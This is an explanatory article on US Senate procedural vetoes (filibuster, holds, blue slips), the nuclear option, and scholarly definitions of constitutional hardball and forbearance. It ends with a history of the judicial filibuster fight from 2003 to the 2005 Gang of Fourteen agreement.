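# Constitutional hardball and the breakdown of mutual restraint over procedural vetoes in the US Senate

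## The Senate's vetoes and who can abolish them

The United States Senate, the upper house of Congress, has 100 members, two from each state. It passes legislation together with the House of Representatives, and it confirms or rejects the president's nominees for federal judgeships and senior government posts. The final vote on a bill or a nominee takes a simple majority, but a minority of senators, and sometimes one senator alone, can often use the rules of procedure to prevent that vote. This power to block a decision without being able to make it is a procedural veto.

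The minority holds these vetoes, but a simple majority of senators can abolish them at any time. They last only as long as the minority refrains from blocking everything it could and the majority refrains from abolishing them. This mutual restraint broke down over nominations between 2003 and 2017, but the veto over legislation remains.

### The filibuster and cloture

To filibuster is to block a Senate vote by refusing to let debate end. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (2017), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that the filibuster comes from gaps in the Senate's rules, not from a rule that creates it. When nobody else is speaking, the presiding officer must give the floor to any senator who asks for it, and that senator may talk for as long as he or she wishes. No motion lets a simple majority end debate and pass the bill. A majority can end debate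 by voting to "table" a bill, but that also kills the bill.

Cloture, the Senate vote that ends debate, is governed by Rule XXII of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the vote follows two session days later. It succeeds with three-fifths of the senators "duly chosen and sworn", which means 60 unless there is more than one vacancy. The Senate then has at most 30 more hours before the final vote. Because the threshold is a share of all sitting senators, an absence has the same effect as a vote against cloture. If 59 senators vote for cloture and the other 41 are absent, cloture fails and the filibuster can continue.

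Senators therefore rarely need to give marathon speeches, because a minority of 41 can block a bill by signaling that it will not vote for cloture. In response, the majority leader, who sets the Senate's schedule, may never call the bill up, or its sponsors may water it down until enough opponents relent. The minority can also filibuster most bills twice, first on the motion to take the bill up and then on the bill itself. All this makes filibusters very hard to count. The Congressional Research Service warns that cloture votes are an unreliable measure, since leaders now routinely file for cloture to manage the schedule even when no filibuster is evident, and it considers a definitive list of filibusters infeasible. This also makes it hard to establish whether one party filibustered more than another.

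The Senate adopted its first cloture rule in 1917 and settled on a three-fifths threshold for ending debate in 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975* describes how, in the two decades before that change, senators of both parties who wanted civil rights and social legislation tried to loosen the rule at the start of each new Congress. Ending debate on nominations also took 60 votes until the rule changes of 2013 and 2017, and now a simple majority of those voting can end debate on any nominee. Budget measures can also pass by simple majority, as Greene notes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026), but most other legislation cannot.

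### Vetoes in the hands of one senator

Senate procedure is extremely slow when followed strictly, so the Senate mostly works by unanimous consent. A leader asks to skip a waiting period, set a time for a vote, or approve a batch of uncontroversial nominees, and the request is granted if nobody objects. Any one senator on the floor can block it by objecting.

A hold is advance notice of such an objection. A senator tells his or her party leader, usually in private, that a certain bill or nominee should not come to the floor. Holds are a custom "unrecognized in Senate rules or precedents" (Oleszek 2011, *Proposals to Reform "Holds" in the Senate*). Their force comes entirely from the senator's threat to object.

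A hold can no longer defeat a nominee whom a majority is determined to confirm, but it can delay the vote. Without unanimous consent, the leader must file for cloture, wait two session days and hold roll-call votes. Debate can then last up to two more hours for most nominees, and up to 30 for appeals court judges, Supreme Court justices and the 21 most senior executive posts. A "blanket hold" on a whole group is far more disruptive than a hold on one nominee. The Congressional Research Service notes that the floor time needed to approve large numbers one by one can lead the Senate not to take some of them up. In 2025 the majority made it possible to confirm many executive nominees in groups, which weakened the tactic for those posts but left it intact for most judges.

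The blue slip gives individual senators a say over judges in their own states. When the president nominates someone to a federal court, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee sends a blue form to the two senators from the nominee's home state. A senator who objects returns it with a negative answer or simply keeps it. The practice isn't in the committee's written rules, so the chairman decides what happens next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Blue Slip Process for U.S. Circuit and District Court Nominations* (2025). Some chairmen have let a missing slip block a nomination, while others have treated it as advice. Even so, for the years 1956 to 2016 the Congressional Research Service could identify only four judges whom the Senate confirmed without the support of both home-state senators.

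In 2017 the Judiciary Committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, a Republican, stopped requiring blue slips for nominees to the circuit courts, which hear appeals. Later chairmen of both parties have done the same. Nominees to the district courts, where trials take place, still need positive slips from both home-state senators.

### Changing the rules by the book

The Senate can amend Rule XXII by simple majority, but the resolution to do so is open to debate, so opponents can filibuster it. Cloture on such a resolution requires a larger share than usual, two-thirds of the senators "present and voting". Unlike the usual threshold, this one depends on how many senators vote, so it is 67 if all 100 vote and 60 if only 90 do. The existing rules also bind a new majority after an election, because the Senate treats itself as a continuing body whose rules carry over from one Congress to the next.

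On paper, then, the filibuster is harder to repeal than to overcome. The thresholds as of December 2026 are these:

| What senators want to do | What it takes |
|---|---|
| End debate on most bills | 60 votes |
| End debate on a nomination | Majority of those voting |
| End debate on a change to the standing rules | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Adopt that change once debate is over | Majority of those voting |
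| Act by unanimous consent, with no hold in the way | No objection from any senator |
| Move a district court nominee through committee | Blue slips from both home-state senators, then a committee majority |
| Overrule the presiding officer on what most rules mean | Majority of those voting, if debate on the question is closed |

The last row undoes the third.

### The nuclear option, step by step

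The nuclear option is a simple-majority vote that changes how a Senate rule is applied, either by overruling the presiding officer or by setting a new precedent. It exploits the way the Senate settles procedural disputes. The presiding officer normally doesn't enforce a rule until a senator raises a point of order, and then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who keeps track of past rulings. Any senator may appeal to the full Senate, which usually decides by simple majority, and its decision guides later rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2025) ranks precedents set by a Senate vote as the most authoritative.

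Ordinarily this doesn't threaten the filibuster, because an appeal is itself open to debate and the minority can filibuster it. The Congressional Research Service's *Eight Mechanisms to Enact Procedural Change in the U.S. Senate* (2020) points out that some appeals arise when the rules forbid debate, and 51 votes then settle the question. A majority that wants to get around the filibuster therefore has to create that situation.

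In a hypothetical Senate where cloture on nominations still requires 60 votes, 54 senators support the president's nominee, Judge Marsh, and 46 oppose the nomination.

1. The majority leader files for cloture, and two session days later the Senate votes. The leader wants Marsh confirmed but votes no, because only a senator on the winning side may ask for the vote to be taken again. Cloture fails, with 53 in favor and 47 against.
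2. The leader moves to reconsider the failed vote. The Senate agrees, 54 to 46. The rules allow no debate on this motion or on the cloture vote that it brings back, so for the moment nobody can filibuster anything.
3. The leader raises a point of order: cloture on a nomination takes only a simple majority. Under the rules as they stand, this is false.
4. The presiding officer rules against the leader, since Rule XXII requires three-fifths.
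5. The leader appeals. The appeal concerns a question that is closed to debate, so it is closed to debate as well.
6. The presiding officer asks whether the ruling shall stand as the judgment of the Senate. Forty-six senators vote yes and 54 vote no, and the ruling falls.
7. The Senate now has a new precedent, under which a majority can end debate on a nomination. It repeats the cloture vote, and 54 votes are enough. After at most 30 more hours it confirms Marsh by simple majority.

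The leader needs the ruling in step 4 to go against the leader, because the Senate sets the precedent by reversing that ruling. The text of Rule XXII never changes. It still requires three-fifths and has no exception for nominations, years after the Senate began to read one into it.

The maneuver's legitimacy is disputed. Heitshusen (2017), in *Senate Proceedings Establishing Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations*, explains that it is called "nuclear" because some see it as arguably at odds with established principles of Senate procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Considering Changes in Senate Rules* (2013) goes further and casts doubt on whether it can be done without violating existing rules. Defenders, some of whom prefer the name "constitutional option", answer that the Constitution empowers the Senate to determine its own rules, and that a two-thirds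 requirement stops a majority from using that power. This dispute has never had much bearing on whether the maneuver works because, as Heitshusen points out, the Senate is the final arbiter of what its rules mean. A majority can therefore vote to read "three-fifths" as one-half, and that reading takes effect in practice.

Nothing in the seven steps depends on Marsh being a nominee. A majority could do the same with a bill. After Harry Reid, then the Democratic majority leader, used the method in 2013, a commentary from the Wilson Center, *Senate Leader Reid's Rule Recalls House Czar Speaker Reed*, defined "Reid's rule" as any procedural edict that the leader wishes to impose with the backing of just 50 members. (The vice president, who breaks ties, supplies the last vote.)

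### Restraint on use and restraint on abolition

A minority veto in the Senate therefore exists only while a majority of senators tolerates it, and that majority need not be the majority party. In July 2026, Republicans held 53 seats, and President Trump was demanding that they end the filibuster to pass his voting bill, the Save America Act. Three of their senators could have voted no and the change would still have passed with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Their leader, John Thune, answered that "the votes are not there to do it" (Hannity Staff, *Thune Says Votes Aren't There for Filibuster Change*, 2026).

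Democrats will have 56 seats from January 2027. Because the vice president will oppose them, they will need 51 votes to abolish the filibuster and can lose five. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) counts at least four members of their caucus who have publicly opposed outright abolition. In both cases, the minority's veto over legislation depends on a handful of senators in the majority party.

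Forbearance is the choice not to use a legal power to the full because doing so would damage the system or invite retaliation. In the Senate, the minority shows restraint on use when it holds back from fully using a veto it has, and the majority shows restraint on abolition when it leaves in place a veto it could remove. One kind of restraint can break down while the other continues.

| | Restraint on abolition holds | Restraint on abolition fails |
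|---|---|---|
| **Restraint on use holds** | Most matters reach a vote, and the minority blocks only the few it minds most. | The majority removes a veto that seldom stood in its way, perhaps to be safe from it later. |
| **Restraint on use fails** | The minority blocks whatever it can, and 60 votes become the normal price of a bill. | The minority blocks whatever it can until the majority abolishes the veto and decides alone. |

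Legislation in 2026 belongs in the lower left cell. All Democrats opposed the Save America Act, and *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate* (Phillips, 2026) describes Republicans as well short of the 60 votes they needed to pass it. Yet the Senate kept the filibuster. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports that some senators put their positions on it in writing under pressure from Trump.

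The two restraints differ in how many senators it takes to break them. One senator can place a hold, so restraint in using holds depends on all 100. Sustaining a filibuster against a bill takes 41, and abolishing a veto takes a majority. The restraints also differ in how easily they can be restored. A minority that blocks one bill can let the next one through, but a precedent that abolishes a veto stays in force until the Senate sets another. Whichever party next has the majority could restore the old threshold by the same seven steps, but it would be giving up a power just as it became useful to them.

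The district court blue slip shows the first restraint weakening and putting pressure on the second. According to Grassley (2026), in *Grassley Drills Into Democrats for Bad-Faith Obstruction of Blue Slips*, senators of the opposing party returned hundreds of slips for trial judges and federal prosecutors under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, but returned slips have been "few and far between" in Trump's second term. Grassley is a party to the dispute, and he has boasted elsewhere that Republicans used the slip to keep 30 "liberals" off the bench under Biden. Trump has pressed him to drop the custom, and he has refused. In a post quoted by Good Morning America, he argued that a nominee without a blue slip lacks the votes to get through the committee or the full Senate. But in June 2026 he told Democrats that the practice was becoming "more untenable", and that Senate norms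 "will only survive if there's good faith on all sides".

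## What forbearance and constitutional hardball mean

No rule obliges a senator to return a blue slip. When Grassley told Democrats that Senate norms need good faith on all sides, he was complaining that they had stopped doing what senators of both parties had come to expect of one another. Legal scholars call this kind of expectation a constitutional convention. They call it constitutional hardball when politicians break a convention for high stakes while staying within the law, or arguably within it. Much of the quarrel over the Senate since 2003 is about which moves count as hardball.

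### Constitutional conventions

A convention in this sense has nothing to do with the assemblies that draft constitutions, like the one in Philadelphia in 1787. The usage is British, and the jurist A.V. Dicey made it familiar. Pozen (2014), in *Self-Help and the Separation of Powers*, a study of how the branches of the US government retaliate against each other, sets out six conditions that a constitutional convention meets on the standard view:

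1. It is a norm about how a country's own government behaves.
2. It emerges from decentralized processes, so nobody enacts it.
3. Officials regularly follow it.
4. They follow it out of a sense of obligation.
5. No court will directly enforce it.
6. Officials who break it face political sanctions, and perhaps a bad conscience.

Most writers seem to treat these conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient, though they rarely say so. Some would add a seventh condition, that the norm must concern the major institutions and officers of government.

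The federal budget process depends on such norms. Congress often gives an agency a lump sum and explains in a committee report how it wants the agency to spend the money. The report isn't law, but agencies treat it as authoritative. Before they shift money from one activity to another, they usually ask the appropriations committee for informal approval, even where a statute lets them decide alone. An agency that stopped asking wouldn't risk a lawsuit, but it would still depend on the same committee for next year's money.

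Law, habit and temporary truces can all produce the same outward behavior as a convention. They differ in why people comply and in what a breach brings:

| | Why people comply | What a breach brings |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | The law binds them | Usually, a court can step in |
| **Constitutional convention** | They feel obliged, or believe that others think them obliged | Disapproval and political retaliation |
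| **Habit** | It is familiar or convenient | Nothing much |
| **Truce of convenience** | It pays both sides for now | The other side stops holding back too |

A convention can become law. For most of American history, only a convention kept presidents from serving more than two terms. Politicians began to question it in the late 1800s, Franklin Roosevelt broke it by winning a third consecutive term in 1940, and the Twenty-Second Amendment then made it law. Writing a convention down does not by itself make it law. The State Department periodically sends two congressional committees a list of the significant international agreements it has cleared for negotiation. The Senate recorded this practice in a 1978 resolution, but the practice is still a convention because a resolution of one chamber has no legal force.

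It can be hard to tell a habit from a convention, which people feel obliged to follow. If a committee that always met on Tuesdays moves to Wednesdays, nobody has a grievance, because the Tuesday meeting was only a habit. Adrian Vermeule, the legal scholar whose overview Pozen draws on, puts the president's annual pardon of a Thanksgiving turkey in the same category and says a president could drop it without penalty. Pozen disagrees, arguing that advisers would warn the president about public disapproval and the pardons would continue. He concludes that the pardon is a convention, although it may be too far from the business of government to be a constitutional one.

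The fourth condition also separates a convention from a truce. Suppose two senators from rival parties each have a bill pending, and neither objects to the other's. Once one bill has passed, its sponsor no longer has a reason to hold back and blocks the other. The other sponsor will be angry, but the rest of the Senate has no reason to object. But when a senator breaks a convention, people with no stake in the bill also object, because they thought the norm bound everyone.

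The difference between a convention and a truce can stay hidden for years. Under Pozen's definition, officials may comply with a convention only because they fear a backlash, as long as they believe that others in the system think the norm ought to bind them. A convention kept for that reason looks like a truce until somebody stands to gain by breaking it. Pozen counts the Senate's filibuster norms as conventions, but senators' behavior in 2026 fits either reading. Thune told Trump that the votes to end the filibuster weren't there, but he didn't indicate whether the holdouts felt bound by a norm or were thinking ahead to being in the minority.

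### Forbearance and mutual toleration

Conventions can require officials to act as well as to hold back. For instance, presidents are expected to tell senators about planned recess appointments, and agencies are expected to keep congressional committees informed. Forbearance refers only to holding back, and it can exist without a convention, as when a senator decides for private reasons not to object to a unanimous consent request.

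The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt popularized the idea of institutional forbearance in *How Democracies Die* (2018). They use the term to mean that politicians restrain themselves in using their legal powers and avoid acts that follow the letter of the law but plainly violate its spirit. They compare democracy to a game that both teams want to keep playing. A team that cripples its opponents, or enrages them so much that they quit, may win but have no one to play against afterward.

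Levitsky and Ziblatt pair forbearance with mutual toleration, which means that rival parties accept each other as legitimate. The parties may dislike each other and think each other's policies disastrous, but each accepts that the other has an equal right to compete for power and to govern if it wins.

Toleration and restraint are supposed to support each other. A party that regards its rivals as legitimate can accept losing to them, so it has less reason to use every available power to keep them out. Its restraint gives the rivals evidence that it isn't trying to destroy them, which makes it easier for them to tolerate the party in turn. Losing one can also weaken the other. A Senate minority that believes the majority will ruin the country has a reason to block everything. The majority then concludes that the minority will never let it govern, and becomes more willing to take away the minority's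 veto.

This mechanism is plausible but hard to test, because observers mostly infer toleration from the restraint it is meant to explain. Restraint may also have other causes, including political incentives. *Finding a floor for inter branch conflict*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, describes routine filibusters, repeated shutdowns and the Senate's rule changes by simple majority as a steady erosion of the political incentives for forbearance, at a time when "negative partisanship", hostility to the other party, often rewards politicians for pushing hard. On that view, a senator could fully accept the other party's legitimacy and still stop holding back, because restraint had become too politically damaging at home.

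Pozen describes the norm more loosely. He writes that members of Congress and the executive seem to accept that they should deal with each other in good faith under an "übernorm of comity and forbearance", though they don't always honor it. This norm is so vague that almost everyone can endorse it and still disagree about whether a forty-first vote against cloture violates it.

### Tushnet's definition and Balkin's objection

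The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet gave the opposite of forbearance its name. Tushnet (2004), in *Constitutional Hardball*, described a practice with three marks:

- **It is legally defensible.** Standard constitutional doctrine supports the move, "though sometimes only barely so".
- **It breaks a shared understanding.** The move is inconsistent with settled "pre-constitutional understandings", the assumptions that politicians normally take for granted and that no court enforces.
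- **The stakes are extremely high.** Control over the national government as a whole is at issue, and the players believe that defeat could set them back permanently.

It is not quite clear how strong the legal case has to be. Tushnet's shorthand definition places hardball "without much question" within the bounds of existing doctrine, which is a much stricter standard than "barely". The nuclear option meets both standards. The Congressional Research Service's doubts about it concern the Senate's own rules, which the Constitution leaves the Senate free to determine.

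Tushnet also thinks politicians play hardball when they see a chance to replace one constitutional order with another. A constitutional order, in his sense, is a deep and lasting set of institutional arrangements. One of his examples is the struggle around *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court first struck down an act of Congress. In 2008 he made the transition between orders part of the definition, calling hardball "definitionally" a transitional phenomenon.

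Jack Balkin, another constitutional scholar, objected in 2008 that hardball is more general than this. Fishkin and Pozen agree in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018), quoting his observation that politicians play hardball both to establish that the Constitution means one thing and not another and to keep themselves and their allies in power for as long as possible. Politicians have the second motive whether or not a constitutional order is about to change.

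The disagreement makes little difference to which moves of recent decades count as hardball, because Tushnet believes that the United States has been in an extended transformation since about 1980, 24 years before he wrote. It matters more for what to expect next. If hardball belongs to transitions, it should subside once one side wins and a new order settles, whereas Balkin's view gives no reason to expect such an end.

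### Fishkin and Pozen's two forms

Fishkin and Pozen set out to make "pre-constitutional understandings" more precise, and they ended up with two ways to play constitutional hardball.

A politician plays constitutional hardball by violating or straining a constitutional convention for partisan ends. Partisan ends are the goals of one side in a political conflict. The sides need not be parties, so a coalition of Republican and Democratic senators could play hardball against a president. The definition includes straining because people accused of breaking a convention often deny that it covered their case. For example, some defenders of the Senate's refusal in 2016 to consider Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court, said that the Senate had often stonewalled nominees to lower courts. Whether that precedent supports their argument depends on how broadly one describes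 the convention, and no one has the authority to decide.

A politician can also play hardball by trying to shift a settled understanding of the Constitution itself, in a way that the other side reasonably sees as unusually aggressive or self-entrenching. The attempt is hasty and opportunistic when one side takes a position that most lawyers had thought plainly wrong and uses an institutional advantage, such as five votes on the Supreme Court, to make it law without the usual long period of public argument. Ordinary attempts to change constitutional law don't count as hardball. Fishkin and Pozen regard the test cases that activists regularly bring, for example, as standard constitutional politics.

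Their examples come from both political sides. Many liberals saw the early lawsuits against the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, as hardball. Filing a lawsuit was normal, but the challenge rested on a distinction between regulating activity and regulating inactivity that liberals thought had no basis in modern doctrine. Many conservatives saw Obama's "deferred action" programs the same way, which sought to shield millions of unlawfully present immigrants from deportation after Congress had failed to change the law.

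Both forms leave opponents feeling cheated, even though no court will say they were. Fishkin and Pozen think the lack of a legal remedy makes that feeling worse. A single move can have elements of both forms. The Senate's nuclear option is mainly a breach of convention, but a majority that defends it by arguing that the Constitution guarantees majority rule over Senate procedure is also making a claim about constitutional meaning.

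### Which moves qualify

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. After the 2000 census, the Texas legislature deadlocked and a federal court drew the map. Republicans then won control of both chambers and in 2003 replaced the court's map with their own. At the next election they went from 15 of the state's 32 US House seats to 21. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld most of the map and found no ban on mid-decade redistricting.

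The Texas redistricting counts as hardball on every account above. It was lawful, the stakes included control of the House, and it broke what Pozen (2019) calls a norm that redistricting happens only at the beginning of a decade. Texas and a similar attempt in Colorado were among Tushnet's original examples. Republicans could argue that the convention did not apply, because a court had drawn the existing map and the legislature had not yet had its turn. That makes the case a good example of why Fishkin and Pozen included "strain" in their definition.

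In 2025 Texas again redrew its map mid-decade, this time at the president's request. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, calls the move "undoubtedly" legal but describes it as the first known case in which a president implored a governor to carry out an immediate partisan gerrymander. California's Democrats responded with a new map of their own. By December 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, both parties had committed to mid-decade redistricting.

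This creates a puzzle for any definition that rests on conventions. If enough states redraw their maps whenever it suits the party in power, the convention against doing so eventually disappears. Redrawing a map would then be ordinary politics, although it would affect voters in the same way as before. Courts could still turn the old norm into law, as the Twenty-Second Amendment did with the two-term limit. *One Decade, One Map*, a law journal essay, argues that state courts should presume that such maps are unlawfully partisan under their state constitutions.

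The Constitution allows a president to fill vacancies without the Senate's consent while the Senate is in recess. Late in 2007, the Senate's Democratic majority used pro forma sessions to prevent President George W. Bush from making such appointments. Every few days, a senator gaveled the empty chamber into session and, usually within a minute, gaveled it out again.

Fishkin and Pozen classify this as hardball because it strained a convention for partisan ends. Many people at the time thought it legal but troubling. It fits Tushnet's definition less well, because control of the national government did not depend on whether Bush could temporarily install a few officials. The sessions have Tushnet's third mark only if one sees them as part of a larger struggle.

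In January 2012 Obama treated similar pro forma sessions as a sham and made recess appointments. The Justice Department defended the appointments using what its lawyers called "a practical construction" of the Constitution, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in 2014. His move still looks more like hardball than lawbreaking, because he had an arguable case when he acted and officials can only judge a move by the law as it stands at the time.

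A government shutdown happens when Congress and the president fail to agree on funding and agencies without money have to suspend much of their work. Shugerman (2019) explains in *Hardball vs. Beanball* that agencies often kept running through a lapse in funding before the Justice Department reinterpreted the law in 1980 and 1981.

Not every government shutdown is constitutional hardball. In 1982 the government shut down for a day by accident because of scheduling conflicts with social events and fundraisers. Fishkin and Pozen do count the shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 as hardball. By convention, Congress keeps the other branches funded and does not threaten major cutoffs except in unusual circumstances, but a Republican Congress under House Speaker Newt Gingrich used these shutdowns to gain leverage over President Clinton in budget negotiations.

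It is harder to tell which side is playing hardball in a shutdown, since a shutdown needs two sides that refuse to give way. During the shutdown of 2018–2019, then the longest on record, the Associated Press posted that "it takes two to tango" and partly retracted the post after criticism. In *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, a reply to critics written during that shutdown, Fishkin and Pozen think it is better to ask which side is demanding a change to the existing terms. Democrats had repeatedly voted to reopen the government without new conditions. President Trump was holding out for $5.7 billion for a border wall, and had said before the shutdown began that he would be "proud" to cause it.

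They treat this as strong evidence, not proof, because an emergency might arise that the last budget could not have covered. By the same test, Senate Democrats also played hardball in January 2018, when they forced a shutdown to get legislation for immigrants who had arrived as children. They gave up within three days.

A senator who calls the president a disgrace breaches etiquette but does not change how the government operates, so Fishkin and Pozen say that rhetorical attacks will rarely qualify as constitutional hardball. Tushnet is a little more open to counting them. In a 2017 interview that Fishkin and Pozen cite, he said that rhetoric can count if it is "inconsistent with settled ways of doing things". The State of the Union address might provide an example. By convention, presidents frame it in at least superficially nonpartisan or bipartisan terms, so a president who used it purely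 to attack the other party would be breaking a convention, though it is doubtful how much effect this would have.

A plainly illegal act is not constitutional hardball. If a majority leader who is two votes short orders guards to keep six opponents out of the chamber until the vote is over, that is lawbreaking, because no respectable legal argument supports it. An act also doesn't become hardball just because it is, or may be, illegal. Fishkin and Pozen note that some of the Obama administration's surveillance may have been unlawful, but it did not upset the rules by which the parties dealt with each other.

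Constitutional hardball is also different from a constitutional crisis, though people confuse the two. A 2017 post on the law blog Balkinization notes that politicians constantly accuse each other of misreading the Constitution. As long as courts or ordinary politics settle the dispute, the constitution is working as it should. Politicians can stretch an unspoken rule of fair play, even in ugly ways, without bringing the system close to collapse.

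A party can seek a very large constitutional change without playing hardball, because whether a tactic counts as hardball depends largely on procedure. In 2014 Senate Democrats cast a largely symbolic vote for an ambitious constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court decision on campaign spending. A critic cited the vote as an example of Democratic hardball, and Fishkin and Pozen replied that proposing an amendment is "the epitome of playing by the rules".

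### Hardball and beanball

The metaphor comes from baseball, and Shugerman thinks scholars have applied it too broadly. A pitcher who throws close to a batter to make him step back is playing hardball, a legal tactic that fans admire. A pitcher who throws at the batter's head to injure him is throwing a beanball. The umpire ejects him, and the teams may brawl.

Shugerman would keep "hardball" for aggressive but legitimate political moves and use "beanball" for tactics that are fundamentally antidemocratic because they knock opponents out of the contest. His main example is making it harder for particular groups to vote. He also includes extreme gerrymandering, marginalizing racial minorities and using the Justice Department for partisan prosecutions.

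Fishkin and Pozen accept the moral point but doubt that anyone can draw a bright line, because deciding what is "fundamentally antidemocratic" requires a theory of democracy, and people disagree about those. So they would treat beanball as an especially bad kind of hardball. Woodward-Burns, in *Counter-Majoritarian Constitutional Hardball*, describes a type that would be hard to classify, in which legislators bend lawmaking rules to win a legislative majority without winning a majority of voters. This makes some votes count for less without taking away anyone's right to vote.

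Redistricting shows why it is best to use the two labels for separate questions. The 2003 Texas map fits Fishkin and Pozen's definition because of its timing. Shugerman looks instead at how badly a map distorts the contest, and a legislature can draw an extreme gerrymander in the first year of a decade without breaking any convention about timing. Most fights over Senate procedure fall on the milder side of his line because, although a filibuster can defeat a bill and the nuclear option can defeat a filibuster, neither takes away anyone's vote at the next election.

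### Why the label does not settle whether a move was wrong

A move is hardball if it is lawful, or arguably lawful, and strains a shared understanding. Whether it is wrong depends partly on the value of that understanding. Fishkin and Pozen compare two examples of hardball. In one, a Senate majority weakens the blue slip, as Republicans did in 2017. In the other, election officials purge the voter rolls by crudely matching names and birthdays, knowing that this will remove many lawful voters and benefit their own party. The blue slip's value to democracy was always doubtful, and many people in both parties might agree in the abstract that confirmations would work better without it. But a purge that disenfranchises opponents needs a justification so strong that one may never exist.

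Some conventions have protected serious injustice. Levitsky and Ziblatt, who value mutual toleration highly, acknowledge that American parties learned to tolerate each other only after Reconstruction, once they had largely dropped the rights of Black Southerners from national politics. In 1953 and 1957, senators who wanted civil rights laws tried and failed to loosen the cloture rule. Overriding the rule by a simple majority would have been hardball under Fishkin and Pozen's definition, which covers coalitions across party lines, but few people today would blame the senators for it.

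The purpose of a move also matters. Wake Up To Politics' *Playing Constitutional Hardball*, a newsletter article, observes that filibustering a judge or redrawing a district map mid-decade isn't inherently dangerous, but that much depends on the spirit in which politicians do it. A post on Balkinization (2018) suggests that officials who break norms in response to a president's attacks on their agencies can best defend doing so when they are countering a constitutional wrong. Both tests are hard to apply because nearly everyone who plays hardball claims good intentions and usually claims to be responding to something.

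A test that is harder to satisfy by assertion is whether supporters of a reform would still want it if the other party benefited. A senator who favors abolishing the filibuster only while in the majority fails this test. It works best for lasting changes to institutions and is less useful for a shutdown or a blocked nominee, where the goal is to win once.

Fishkin and Pozen argue that all constitutional hardball, even when justified, creates risks for the system because it can weaken the trust and cooperation on which other conventions depend. They also suggest that hardball may be especially defensible when it gives the vote to people who ought to have it. These considerations can conflict in the Senate, where a majority that wants to pass a far-reaching voting rights law may be unable to overcome a filibuster without changing the rules by simple majority. It then has to weigh the value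 of the law against what it and its opponents might do with the new precedent.

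## From the 2003 judicial filibusters to the 2017 rule change

Senate majorities of both parties eventually changed the rules during the fight over nominations, which began with the federal appeals courts. Oleszek (2005), in *The "Memorandum of Understanding"*, points out that the Supreme Court was then deciding about 80 cases a year and the regional appeals courts more than 63,000. Presidents also look for Supreme Court justices on the appeals courts, especially the District of Columbia (D.C.) Circuit, where three of the nine justices of 2005 had served.

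Nine moves led from the filibusters of 2003 to the end of the 60-vote threshold for nominees. Both parties trace the quarrel further back, and each says the other started it.

### Move 1: Democrats filibuster ten appeals court nominees (2003–2004)

Republicans regained control of the Senate and its Judiciary Committee in the November 2002 elections. Democrats had used their committee majority to stop several of President George W. Bush's judicial nominees. Once in the minority, they began using the filibuster instead.

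The best-known case is Miguel Estrada, whom Bush nominated to the D.C. Circuit. Estrada had immigrated from Honduras and argued 15 cases before the Supreme Court, as Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader, recalled in the Congressional Record (2005). In 2003, his supporters tried seven times to end debate through a cloture vote and failed each time. The last attempt received 55 votes in favor and 43 against. That would have been enough to confirm him, but the Senate never held a confirmation vote, and he withdrew.

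The Congressional Research Service's *Cloture Attempts on Nominations* lists every nomination on which senators sought cloture up to November 20, 2013. In 2003 and 2004, Republicans tried and failed 21 times to end debate on ten appeals court nominees: seven times on Estrada, four on Priscilla Owen, two each on William Pryor and Carolyn Kuhl, and once each on six others.

Democrats dropped the restraint on using the filibuster to keep judicial nominees with majority support from coming to a vote. Before 2003, Abe Fortas, President Lyndon Johnson's 1968 nominee for chief justice, was the only judicial nominee on the list who had lost a cloture vote and never won confirmation. The list omits nominees whom leaders never brought to the floor, though, and Oleszek notes that more than 60 of President Clinton's judicial candidates got no hearing or waited years for the Senate to act.

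Democrats justified the filibusters by arguing that Bush's candidates were outside the judicial mainstream and that the Constitution doesn't require the Senate to vote on a nominee. Bush got around the filibuster of Pryor by giving him a recess appointment in early 2004, according to *Senate Democrats Quickly Sour on Gang of 14 Agreement*, by a conservative commentator at Confirmation Tales.

### Move 2: Republicans threaten to abolish the judicial filibuster (2005)

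The 2004 elections gave Republicans 55 seats. Frist proposed up to 100 hours of debate on each judicial nominee, followed by a guaranteed vote. Harry Reid, the Democratic minority leader, opposed any curb on the right to filibuster. Their talks broke down on May 16, 2005, and Frist indicated he would use the nuclear option before the end of the month.

Frist was threatening to end the majority's restraint by abolishing the filibuster, though only for judicial nominees. Republicans argued that the Constitution requires only a majority to confirm a nominee, and that a minority was blocking the vote. Democrats warned that they would retaliate by slowing all but the most essential Senate business, and reminded Republicans that they might need the filibuster themselves one day.

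On May 18 Frist called up Owen's nomination, with a cloture vote due on May 24 that everyone expected to fail. Oleszek sketches what might have followed, and it differs from the method the Senate used later:

1. A senator raises a point of order that further debate on Owen is merely a delaying tactic and must end.
2. The presiding officer, perhaps Vice President Dick Cheney, agrees.
3. Democrats appeal, and can filibuster the appeal.
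4. A Republican moves to table the appeal. That motion allows no debate and passes by simple majority.
5. The ruling stands, and the Senate has a precedent against judicial filibusters.

Here the majority needs a friendly ruling from the chair, not one to overturn. Frist never got to try his plan.

### The Gang of Fourteen

On May 23, the day before the planned vote, seven Republicans and seven Democrats signed a memorandum of understanding. The press called them the Gang of Fourteen. Roll Call's *Deal Averts Showdown* (2005) reported that the agreement cut short months of preparation for the nuclear option.

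The seven Democrats promised to vote for cloture on Owen, Pryor and Janice Rogers Brown, but made no such promise about William Myers and Henry Saad. They agreed to filibuster future nominees only under "extraordinary circumstances". In return, the seven Republicans promised not to support any change or reinterpretation of the rules that would force a vote on a judicial nominee. The signers also urged the president to consult senators of both parties before choosing judges.

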